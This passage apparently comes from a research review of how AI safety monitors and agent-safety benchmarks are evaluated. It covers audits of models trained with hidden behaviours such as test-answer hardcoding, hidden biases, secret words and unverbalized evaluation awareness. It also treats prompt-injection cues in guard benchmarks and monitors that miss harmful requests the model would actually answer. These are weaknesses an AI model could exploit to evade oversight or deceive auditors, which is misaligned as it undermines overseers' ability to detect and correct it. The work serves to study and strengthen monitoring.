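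A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent investigated each model through ordinary chat, with at most one extra tool, and then made ten guesses. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools were all black-box, meaning that they use only the model's inputs and outputs:

- Text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside a chat, raised the success rate to 58.0%.
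- User sampling, in which it writes the user's next message, raised it to 53.2%.
- Prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, raised it to 51.6%.

White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped on some models. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and with the weaker method of training against confessions. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same method, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models trained with the stronger method.

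Every agent could also chat with the model, so these figures measure what a tool adds to questioning the model, which is the comparison an auditor needs. They are less useful for comparing black-box with white-box access. The three best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, and without the helper the same techniques scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat. The white-box tools that read activations did so on 50 generic prompts. Some of the black-box lead may therefore come from using a wider range of prompts. Running the white-box tools on the helper's prompts would test this.

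Text completion also suited the half of the models that the researchers had trained on documents. It found the behaviour in 83% to 87% of runs on these models, probably because they tend to write similar documents when asked to continue raw text. No tool added more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, which the researchers had trained on conversations and with the stronger method against confessions.

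An agent can also have the evidence and fail to use it. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features with readable labels, found features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding. The low success rates of white-box tools therefore don't prove that activations lack the information. For a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, an activation oracle succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 1 for chat alone and 15 for prefilling with the helper.

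Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. On models trained to keep secrets, black-box methods did best, but white-box methods still beat simple baselines.

### Internal evidence in written reports

An auditor given internal evidence may cite it even when it is irrelevant. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write reports on 60 passages of AI policy, varying the supporting evidence while keeping the passage and instructions the same. The internal evidence described the activations of another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. In a shuffled condition, the internal evidence came from a different passage.

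| Evidence besides the passage | Citations per report |
|---|---|
| Notes on the passage's text | 3.87 |
| Internal evidence | 10.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 9.65 |

The report writer cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence, so the number of citations doesn't show whether the evidence was useful. Human reviewers gave 39 of the 60 shuffled reports at least 4 out of 5 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. The writer could get the policy right from the passage and then add irrelevant citations. Only 3 of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak.

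On its own, even the right internal evidence didn't improve the reports. Reports written with it scored 4.60 for correctness and 3.25 for tying claims to the passage, compared with 4.68 and 4.52 for reports written with the notes. Adding internal evidence to the notes raised usefulness from 4.68 to 4.92, but the combined package held seven times as many items as the notes alone. Because the passage determines what a correct report should contain, the experiment can show that internal evidence distracts a writer but gives that evidence little chance to help. The six tasks at the start of this section have the same limit.

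### Comparing levels of access

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) compared three audits while varying the auditor's access to the model's internals, query limit and maximum classifier size. The value of access depended on what the label described.

The first audit measured the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the classifier was large enough, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is defined by the outputs.

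The second tested whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. When the auditor saw only a yes-or-no prediction, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 no matter how much data the auditor had. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised it by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by another 0.05. Unlike a single yes-or-no prediction, the activations contain traces of the input that produced them.

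The third audit, of lie detection in four large language models, also seems to favour access to activations. With 3,000 labelled transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.90 without hidden layers and 0.98 with one. But the inputs were unequal, as in Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage tests. A system prompt telling the models to lie or to be truthful affected the activations but was not included in the text classifier's input.

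The text baseline was also weak. It used compressed word counts, which don't show whether a statement is true. The researchers kept only statements that the model answered correctly under neutral prompts, so a lie in this test was essentially a wrong answer. A language model that could answer the same questions correctly could probably have predicted most labels from the text alone.

On other kinds of lies, the average AUROC of classifiers with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had partly learned to detect the instruction. On Llama, the drop was smallest for a kind of lie that can also be requested in a system prompt. Testing a classifier that gets the system prompt and the reply, but no activations, would show how much of the 0.08 lead remains.

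### Where the text is silent

Supporters of white-box tools can reasonably object to much of this evidence. If the text already contains the answer, activations have nothing to add, so a tie with a text baseline doesn't show whether the tools would help when the text lacks the answer. Auditors care most about those cases, such as a model that deliberately underperforms without writing down why.

Denamganaï answers that claims readers can check against the text are the easy case, and that if an explanation gets those wrong, there is no reason to trust it on harder ones. This is a fair reason for caution, though an explanation could in principle lose details of a conversation and still correctly report a model's intentions.

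Denamganaï also tested a harder case, in which Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter after seeing a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The hint changed some answers, but in other cases it named the option the model would have chosen anyway. The two kinds of transcript look alike, so Denamganaï labelled them by running each question again without the hint.

A linear probe could partly separate the two cases, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73 on Qwen's two question sets and 0.76 to 0.87 on Gemma's. None of the 1,095 explanations mentioned a hint. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, so anyone who knew the right answers could score 0.82 on one question set. Once this shortcut was removed, monitors that read the explanations gained at most 8%. On questions where the shortcut couldn't help, Qwen's probe scored 0.84, with a wide interval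 of 0.67 to 0.96.

So the activations contained information that the explanations left out. However, the probe learned from labelled examples, and the explanations covered only one position in the text. Whether the text alone reveals the answer depends on how many texts the auditor can request. An auditor who can query the model needs neither tool, because asking the question again without the hint reveals the answer, much as a second run did in Xu's leak tests.

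A suitable task needs a label that depends on something outside the text, such as how developers trained the model. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, use models trained with a secret word that never appears in their outputs. This task still needs a text baseline, because the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to hint at a secret word sometimes revealed it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, and swaps the order of the two options to cancel any preference for the later one. The text baseline should receive the same prompts, because Devbunova found that prompt format alone can separate tests from ordinary use.

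The verbaliser must not be able to answer the test questions from its own training. Li and colleagues suggest using facts from after its training data ends, or questions that it and the target answer differently, to see whether the target's activations change the verbaliser's answer. Another check is to give the verbaliser activations from the wrong model and use the result as a floor. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied this check to models that each had a different word to detect. With Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the explanations for models with some other word, so finding it in the right model's explanation is weak evidence of detection.

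The simplest way to prevent a verbaliser from relying on the text is to run two models on the same text. Suppose researchers train one copy of the payment agent to ignore spending limits for a favoured supplier and leave another copy unchanged. They run both copies on identical transcripts and ask a verbaliser which copy produced each set of activations. A text-only baseline scores 50% by construction, so a consistently higher score must come from the activations. A second baseline should let a language model question both copies without seeing any activations, because an unusual answer about that supplier might identify the altered copy.

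## Released benchmarks re-tested with baselines that see too little

In the payment example, a classifier that reads only the transcript scores 50% because the transcript never states the spending limit. If it scored 85% instead, something in the transcripts would have to reveal the labels, perhaps because the benchmark's builders had described over-limit payments in a different style. A monitor could then do well on the benchmark without comparing any amount with a limit.

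Several groups have run this test on benchmarks that other researchers had already released and used. Unlike the rules and extraction systems described earlier, the baseline here is deliberately given too little information for a fair comparison, so a high score counts against the benchmark.

### Guessing the relation from one sentence

The best-known case is SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs described at the start. To build it, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one possibly true, and one definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-count classifier on the new sentences without the captions. It got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar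 collection with more varied texts, it got 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

The crowd workers' habits explain much of this. To contradict a caption, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "never", or mentioned a cat when the caption described a dog. To write something that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause, which made these sentences the longest. To write something that must be true, they often deleted words from the caption or replaced "dog" with "animal". They may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions, where the worked example described two running dogs as "animals outdoors".

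Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into easy examples, which the classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. They released the hard sets for others to use. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on its hard ones. The 72.7% may slightly understate the model's ability, because the wording of the hard examples tends to point to the wrong label, which penalises a model that gives the wording any weight.

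Deleting the easy examples from the training data can create new cues. If a builder removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

### Detecting training data without looking at the model

A membership-inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. People use these attacks to look for copyrighted material or to check whether a model was trained on a test. Since developers rarely publish their training data, researchers usually test these attacks on texts that a model probably trained on (members) and similar texts that it can't have trained on (non-members).

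Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such datasets with blind baselines, which never query the model. The baselines beat the best published attack on all eight. Five of the datasets are shown here.

| Dataset | What the blind baseline used | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Words in the article | Recall at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
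| Gutenberg | Format of the book's preface | Recall at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | Unusual strings of characters | Recall at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| BookMIA | Words in the excerpt | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, adjacent months | Single rare words | Recall at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. A program that checks whether the latest date on each page is before 2023 identifies 52.3% of members, more than the best attack does.

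The builders of some other datasets had tried hard to prevent this. For LAION-MI, a collection of image captions, they translated foreign captions into English to get non-members, then kept a subset that was hard to tell from the members on average. But some member captions contained stray Russian letters or special spaces, which the translation program rarely or never produced. For the Gutenberg dataset, the builders matched the books' publication years. But the website had changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html", so the preface showed roughly when each book had joined the collection. Even without any formatting, the blind baseline identified 16.6% of members from the books' text.

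Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations tell us nothing about whether models leak their training data. They are right about the published scores, but an attack could still pick up real information from the model that isn't in the words, even if it scores lower than a word counter. Conditional probing could check this by measuring how much the attack's score adds to what the words alone predict.

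Das and colleagues propose testing attacks only on models whose developers split the data at random before training. Members and non-members then come from the same distribution, so a blind baseline can do no better than chance. Such models exist for the Pile, a public text collection with an official test set, and for the DataComp benchmarks, whose developers trained models on random samples of a larger pool. If the developers filtered a sample before training, the evaluator has to apply the same filter to the non-members.

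### Why a failed test clears nothing

Feng and colleagues showed that when a partial-input baseline fails, that rules out only one shortcut. A combination of fields may still give away the answer, and no baseline restricted to one field can detect that.

A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 agent transcripts, divided into four cells of 250. The programs that generated the transcripts left one recurring wording pattern in the user's request and another in the tool's log.

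| | Log ends with "OK" | Log ends with "Done" |
|---|---|---|
| Request ends with "thanks" | Violation | Permitted |
| Request ends with "please" | Permitted | Violation |

Half of the requests that end with "thanks" and half of those that end with "please" belong to violations, so a classifier that reads only the requests scores 50%. A classifier that reads only the logs also scores 50%. One that reads both can score 100% by learning four combinations, without knowing anything about what the agent was allowed to do. The total-variation distance is 0 for each field alone and 1 for the pair. Feng and colleagues built a three-label version of this from SNLI by adding one code word to each sentence.

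A sound benchmark can produce the same pattern. Suppose the label is whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. The customer's name and the owner's name may each predict nothing alone, but comparing them gives the answer. Both baselines fail in either case, so an evaluator needs another way to find out what information the combination contains.

SNLI itself has clues of this kind. When Feng and colleagues gave their classifier the last noun of the first sentence along with the whole second sentence, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so one extra word solved 15% of the examples the classifier had previously got wrong. For example, given "camera" and "The young boy is crying", it correctly answered "contradiction", probably because children in the training captions smile at cameras. One could call that weak evidence rather than a flaw in the data, but it isn't the reasoning the task is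 supposed to test.

Filtering a dataset against weak baselines has the same limit. SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense, uses wrong answers chosen because they fooled a group of simple classifiers, some of which saw only part of the input. BERT, a stronger model that read the full input, then solved the dataset easily.

### A leaky dataset doesn't always produce a cheating model

A model trained on leaky data does not necessarily rely on the leak. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI with RoBERTa, a language model in the BERT family. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a word counter had got right, then rewrote the first sentence of each so that the correct label changed. In one example, the second sentence was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," and they edited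 the first sentence, a caption, to move the girl from a green field to the Sahara.

The second sentence stayed the same, so a model that relied on its wording would mostly repeat the old label and be wrong. RoBERTa averaged 73% on the 300 edited examples, down from 91% on the ordinary test set, while a word counter that read both sentences got 16%. RoBERTa had evidently learned to use the context. It was right 76% to 90% of the time on five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time when the edit turned a "might be true" into a "must be true".

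A successful partial-input baseline therefore shows that a model could cheat. Finding out whether it does takes a test of the model itself.

### Three questions about a suspicious cue

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, apply this distinction to guards for AI agents. Their audit asks three questions about a cue such as a tag or a tool's name:

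1. Can a crude rule that reads only the cue predict the labels?
2. Among comparable cases, does the guard block more often when the cue is present?
3. Does the guard's decision change when an evaluator changes only the cue?

The first benchmark re-tested was LinuxArena, a dataset of agent runs in live software environments. Its public sample contains 576 distinct runs with shell commands, of which 176 are attacks. Attack runs tend to have shorter commands, and ranking the runs by average command length alone gives an AUROC of 0.910. A classifier that counts short strings of characters scored 0.934 on environments it hadn't trained on. Differences in style between agents don't explain the result, because command length scored 0.943 on runs by a single model.

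A monitor tested on this sample could therefore score well just by detecting short commands. The one monitor that Demirkiran and Ernstberger could check did more than that. They compared runs of roughly similar length from a subset of 70 human-written attacks and 200 honest runs by Claude Opus. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.607 for command length.

In AgentDojo-Traj, a set of 1,220 agent steps from the TS-Bench collection, the cue was the tool's name. A lookup table classified each step as safe or unsafe based on whether that tool's steps were mostly safe or mostly unsafe in the training data. Its F1 was 0.901 when training and test steps came from the same four domains, which included banking. When the researchers held out a whole domain at a time, F1 fell to 0.495.

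The table did even worse than that lower score suggests. Only 17% of the held-out steps used a tool whose name had occurred in training. The table labeled all the other steps safe, including 209 that were unsafe. It flagged nearly every step with a familiar tool name, for a balanced accuracy of 50.8% on those steps. The table had therefore learned almost nothing that carried over, which a random split would have hidden. A trained guard could benefit from the same overlap between training and test tools, which is a good reason to hold out whole domains when testing one.

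### Paired edits with a placebo

AgentDojo's attacks wrap the injected text in tags containing the word "INFORMATION". In AgentDojo-Traj, all 352 unsafe steps have these tags in their history, and so do 321 of the 868 safe ones. A rule that flags a step if its history contains the tags and the tool's name starts with one of 11 verbs, such as "send" or "delete", has a balanced accuracy of 89.4%.

To answer the second question, Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared how often seven guards blocked safe steps with and without the tags. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.5% of the tagged steps and 0.4% of the others. GPT-5.6 Luna blocked 11.2% and 0.7%, and the gaps for the other five guards were between 3.6 and 5.6 percentage points. These gaps don't prove that any guard reacts to the tags, because a tagged step also has an attack in its history, which is a sensible reason for caution even if the current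 action is harmless.

For the third question, they chose 64 tagged steps, half of them safe, and made four altered copies of each. The first changed the tag to describe the text as untrusted external content. The second replaced the tool's name with a meaningless code but kept its description. The third made both changes. The fourth, a placebo, changed only the spacing of the data file. Because language models can give different verdicts on the same input, the placebo shows how much a guard's decisions vary when nothing relevant has changed. Haiku judged every version three times, in mixed order. Haiku's results follow from the published rates.

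| Version | Safe steps blocked | Unsafe steps blocked | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.1% | 100% | 73.4% |
| Different tag | 36.5% | 100% | 81.8% |
| Coded tool names | 76.0% | 100% | 62.0% |
| Both edits | 47.9% | 100% | 76.0% |
| Placebo | 50.0% | 100% | 75.0% |

Haiku's balanced accuracy varied by 20 points depending on the names of a tag and some tools. Across all 64 steps, relative to the placebo, the new tag lowered the share of steps blocked by 6.8 points (95% range 1.6 to 12.8), and the coded tool names raised it by 13.0 points (95% range 4.9 to 21.7).

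The edits hardly affected the other guards. For Luna, the new tag made no difference on average, and the coded names raised blocking by 1.0 point, the same as the placebo. The researchers ran a compressed copy of TS-Guard, a guard built for this kind of task. It changed its decision on 3 of 64 steps after the tag edit and 3 of 63 after the name edit. GPT-5.5 changed 3 of its 64 decisions after the tag edit and 1 after the name edit, but it judged each version only once, so some of those changes may be noise.

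Luna had the second-largest gap between tagged and untagged steps but didn't respond to the edits, so an evaluator who had stopped at the second question might have wrongly concluded that it depended on the tag. Even for Haiku, changing the tag reduced blocking on safe steps by 17 points, far less than the 74-point gap. However, the replacement was still a tag, and removing it altogether might have had a larger effect.

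Haiku's sensitivity may be justified. The new tag marks the text more clearly as coming from outside, which could help a guard recognise that the agent had ignored it. A meaningless tool name removes a clue to what the action does, so extra caution may be reasonable. No independent reviewer checked that the edits left the correct verdicts unchanged. The researchers picked Haiku because its gap was the largest, so its result isn't typical of guards. The 960 calls to Haiku cost $3.41, so benchmark developers could easily afford the same check before release.

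### A program that always answers "unsafe"

The most ignorant baseline possible reads nothing and gives the same answer every time. On R-Judge, as Wang and colleagues found, this gives an F1 of 0.690, enough to outrank five of 21 real models. The reason is easiest to see when F1 is written in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed cases)

A program that flags everything misses nothing. If a share π of the records is unsafe, its score is therefore

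F1 = 2π / (2π + 1 − π) = 2π / (1 + π)

The result depends only on the share of unsafe records in the test set. It would be 0.18 if 10% were unsafe and 0.95 if 90% were.

F1 doesn't count safe records that a model correctly passes, so a model that is cautious about flagging gets little credit for them. The five models that scored below the constant answer had F1 scores from 0.30 to 0.57. OpenAI's o3-mini passed 97% of safe records, the most of any model, and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B passed only 4% of them, yet its published rates also imply an F1 of about 0.70. Their balanced accuracies were 76% and 52%, so a developer comparing them by F1 would have seen almost no difference between a useful judge and one that flags nearly everything.

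The same calculation helps interpret TS-Guard's scores on AgentHarm-Traj, the other TS-Bench dataset that Demirkiran and Ernstberger audited. Of its 731 steps, 525 are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.836, close to TS-Guard's 0.902. But harmful tasks contribute about seven steps each and harmless ones fewer than two. When every task counts equally, TS-Guard's F1 drops to 0.719 and the constant answer's drops to 0.535, so the gap between them grows from 0.07 to 0.18. TS-Guard's balanced accuracy also rises slightly, from 75.4% to 77.6%.

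### Response length as a detector

Hallucination detectors try to identify a model's false answers. Some measure the model's uncertainty about its words, and others compare several answers to the same question. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested five of these methods against three measures of answer length: the length of one answer, the average length of ten answers, and how much the ten lengths varied. It used two small models and three sets of questions, and a language-model judge labeled the answers. The scores are average AUROC.

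| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five detectors | 0.784 | 0.732 |
| Worst of the five detectors | 0.678 | 0.635 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

No length measure beat the best detector on average, but average length beat four of the five detectors on Mistral. The best length measure for Llama was the worst for Mistral, so someone would have to choose the measure on validation data for each model. Eigenscore, one of the detectors, correlated with length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it may mostly measure length, using more compute than measuring it directly.

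A user could reasonably rely on length if wrong answers really are longer, but length can also determine the labels, which is a more serious problem. Many earlier evaluations counted an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a short reference answer, was too low. By that standard, answers of more than 100 tokens always failed, even if they were true. On one set of questions, Eigenscore's AUROC for Mistral was 0.873 with ROUGE labels and 0.669 with the judge's. Repeating sentences in the answers, which adds no new claims, raised a score measured with ROUGE from 0.852 to 0.964.

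Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, found that response length also predicts errors when models interpret chest X-rays. Six models answered three questions about each of 856 images, which asked them to describe the findings, say whether a particular finding was present, and suggest possible diagnoses. Length had an AUROC of 0.782 across all 15,408 responses and 0.908 for one model. Wang and Li suggest having a person review long responses.

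Much of that score comes from which question was asked. Responses about diagnoses were long and contained an error 95% of the time, while answers to yes-or-no questions were short and contained one 33% of the time. The published rates imply that a baseline using only which question was asked would have an AUROC of about 0.84. That is higher than the 0.782 for length and about the same as the 0.843 that Wang and Li report for a fitted model using length alone. The hospital's software already has that information, so the baseline would need no extra data.

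Within each question type, length scored 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions. Even the 0.789 may be misleading, because about two thirds of the error-free responses about diagnoses came from BiomedCLIP, which returns a short list of matching labels instead of writing a report. Using only whether a response came from BiomedCLIP would score about 0.77. Prompt format caused a similar problem in the probes for evaluation awareness. To find out whether length adds anything, an evaluator should compare responses by the same model to the same type of question.

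### A bias that two model judges missed

Reading a benchmark's examples one at a time is a poor way to find these problems, because each example can look fine while the whole set has a pattern. Xu encountered this with the first, handwritten version of the data-leak benchmark, which two language-model judges had approved without objection.

A sign test, which needs only a count, detected the bias. If Xu had assigned the values without bias, the other customer's value should have been larger or later in about half of the 28 pairs that had a natural order. It was larger or later in 25. The probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, in 28 fair coin flips is 2 × (3,276 + 378 + 28 + 1) / 2²⁸, or about 1 in 36,000. The numbers in brackets count the ways to get three, two, one or no exceptions.

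The bias had affected Xu's conclusions about the monitors as well as their scores. One model had scored exactly 50% under every procedure and so seemed impossible to improve, but it reached 79% on the corrected data. Reasoning had also appeared to make monitors worse, but the corrected data reversed that finding.

A sign test can detect only the pattern that someone thought to count. Xu's corrected version assigns the values at random, which rules out every such pattern in their assignment, including ones nobody has thought of. Other parts of a transcript can still reveal the answer. When Xu later built longer sessions, an automatic check found two pieces of filler text that happened to contain possible values of the private data.

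## What benchmark surveys and reports on deployed monitors show

Two large surveys of agent benchmarks appeared in 2026. One recorded whether benchmarks state a policy. Without a stated policy, it is hard to tell two methods to look for the same thing. Neither survey counted how often papers give a baseline the same inputs as the method they propose.

### Benchmarks without a stated policy

Hong and colleagues searched papers from January 2022 to March 2026 and found 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of tool-using agents. They sorted the benchmarks by the instructions each gives the agent.

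| Stated policy | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent should refuse to forge a passport, but no instruction says so | 49 (61%) |
| Vague goals | Refuse anything "unsafe", with no definition | 19 (24%) |
| Checkable rules for the agent | Don't help with a booking if any of its flights has already flown | 5 (6%) |
| Checkable rules for single tasks | Ask permission before clicking a particular button | 2 (3%) |
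| Unclear | – | 5 (6%) |

Only 7 of the 80 benchmarks (9%) therefore have a policy that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has checkable rules for the agent as a whole. Such rules are easier to write for a specialised agent, such as an airline's booking agent, but 20 of the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents also lack them.

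The 9% doesn't measure how many papers made fair comparisons, because a researcher could work out a missing policy from the labels and give it to every method. Hong and colleagues planned to do this for those 20 benchmarks but found too many contradictions. In one, the agent should refuse to say whether a sales lead is qualified "considering recent discussions", but should answer when the question begins "after assessing recent discussions". No sensible rule fits both labels, so a classifier could get both right only by memorising the wording.

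An unstated policy puts rules and prompts at a greater disadvantage than trained monitors, because a trained monitor can infer the policy from labelled examples, while the author of a rule or prompt has to guess it. Suppose the company in the payment example tolerates payments up to 10% over the limit, but the benchmark doesn't mention this, and 100 of the 500 permitted payments fall in that range. A rule that flags everything over the limit catches all 500 violations but passes only 400 permitted payments, for a balanced accuracy of 90%. A trained monitor that has learned the tolerance might score 98%. The rule would score 100% if its author knew about the tolerance, so the monitor's 8-point lead comes from the missing information, which lowers the rule's score by 10 points. With the same information, the rule would lead by 2 points.

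### Rules for scoring

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) classified 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and found that 28 score agents with fixed rules. This is consistent with the 9% figure because a scoring rule is often useless as a policy. InjecAgent, for example, checks whether the agent called the tool the attacker wanted it to call. A deployed monitor wouldn't know which tool that was, so a baseline using this rule would have information the monitor lacks and would only repeat the labelling procedure.

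The same survey found that 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only safety, so an agent that refuses every task would get a perfect score on them. Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found almost no agreement about which models were safest. Their measure of agreement, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement, was 0.10. Some disagreement is reasonable because the benchmarks test different risks. One benchmark also gave ten of the twelve models a score of exactly 0, so it could hardly rank them.

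Li and colleagues propose eight things that every new benchmark should report, including the threat model, the rate of unnecessary refusals and the variation between runs. The list doesn't include what information a monitor or its baseline receives. The omission is understandable for benchmarks that mostly test agents, but many researchers reuse them to test monitors.

Surveys like these count practices, so they can't measure how much unequal information has inflated published results. Measuring that would require rerunning a representative sample of comparisons with matched inputs. In the few cases where researchers varied the inputs, the effect was large for ECSO and small for Llama Guard 4, so there is no typical figure.

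### Asking a general model whether a request is harmful

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark with 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. They tested five specialised supervision systems and six general models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same text. They simply asked the general models to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

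The BELLS score weights the share of plain harmful prompts caught and the share of harmful jailbreaks caught at 25% each, and the share of plain benign prompts passed at 50%. A program that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. The general models scored 0.825 to 0.926, and the specialised systems scored 0.646 to 0.820. The best specialised system, NeMo, was itself a general model (GPT-3.5) with a more elaborate prompt, and the difference between its score and the weakest general model's was within the noise.

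The systems received the same text but were set up to detect different things. Two of them, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, were meant to detect jailbreaks and flagged almost none of the plain harmful prompts. In a post about the paper, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the researchers defend the comparison by arguing that a real filter has to handle every kind of threat. That is a good reason for a customer not to rely on these two products alone, but it doesn't show that they are bad at detecting jailbreaks.

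Llama Guard 4 is a fairer comparison because its developers built it to recognise harmful content. It caught 63% of plain harmful prompts, averaged over the paper's eleven harm categories, while the general models caught 75% to 86%. Part of this gap could be because Llama Guard 4 uses a more lenient threshold.

The general models were also much larger than most of the specialised systems. A commenter on the post reported that in another study, general models of about the same size as the guards still outperformed them. But those general models had worked examples in their prompts, which gave them information about the labels.

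### Later tests agree only in part

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 newer systems on three separate tasks. The table shows a leading system of each kind and gives false alarms as a share of benign prompts.

| Task | Specialised system | Caught | False alarms | General model | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% |
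| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% | Best of those tested | 69.2% | – |

On harmful requests, where both kinds of system were meant to detect roughly the same thing, the best systems of each kind did not differ significantly. This differs from the earlier result for Llama Guard 4, but both the guards and the prompts had changed, so it is unclear whether guards have improved or the test is easier.

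In the two tasks with a clear winner, the losing systems were set up to detect something other than what the task tested. The benchmark labels a harmless request in a jailbreak template as benign, but jailbreak detectors tend to flag the template itself, so Lakera Guard's balanced accuracy on this task is only 57%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2. On prompt injections, the general models did worse, but their prompt was about harmful content, and Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt about injections might narrow the gap. These results therefore don't show which kind of system is better when both are set up to detect what the task tests.

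The same study found a less obvious kind of unequal information. In the first run, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful requests, far more than any other system, but a different Mistral model had written some of those requests. After the researchers used another model to paraphrase them, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. The small model had apparently recognised a familiar writing style.

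### What a monitor adds to the model's own refusals

These tests give a guard the same credit for every harmful request it catches, even if the model behind it would have refused anyway. Someone deciding whether to install a guard needs to compare it with the protection already in place. Zhang and colleagues measured a guard's share of all refusals, which doesn't provide that comparison either. One commenter on the BELLS post wanted to know how many of the very harmful requests a model answers would be caught by a monitor with a very low false-positive rate.

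Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measures almost exactly this. The study has four steps:

1. Take 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepare an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each, with the same intent.
2. Send every version to Gemma 4 31B eight times. A request counts as answered if the model complies at least once.
3. Set each monitor's threshold so that it flags 1% of 10,000 ordinary user messages.
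4. Calculate recall separately for the requests that the model answers and those it refuses.

Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. The monitors flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. The table gives results for the indirect versions. The last column covers 344 requests that Gemma refused in their blunt version but answered in a softer one.

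| Monitor | AUROC | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught | Missed (of 344) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard (reads activations) | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 261 |

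Every monitor did better on requests where it was less needed. The usual metrics would also have ranked the monitors in the wrong order, because both probes have a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard but catch less than half as many of the answered requests.

Overall recall hides the problem because it is an average weighted by the number of requests in each group. With direct wording, Llama Guard 3 caught 83% of the 576 refused requests and 35% of the 71 answered ones:

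(576 × 0.83 + 71 × 0.35) / 647 = 0.78

A recall of 78% sounds respectable, but only about 25 of the roughly 500 requests it caught were ones that Gemma would have answered.

Combining monitors helped little. Karne tested a combination that flagged a request if any of the seven monitors flagged it. With false alarms limited to 1% for the whole combination, it missed 184 of the 344 requests, more than gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. The monitors tended to miss the same requests, so another monitor mostly added false alarms that counted toward the limit.

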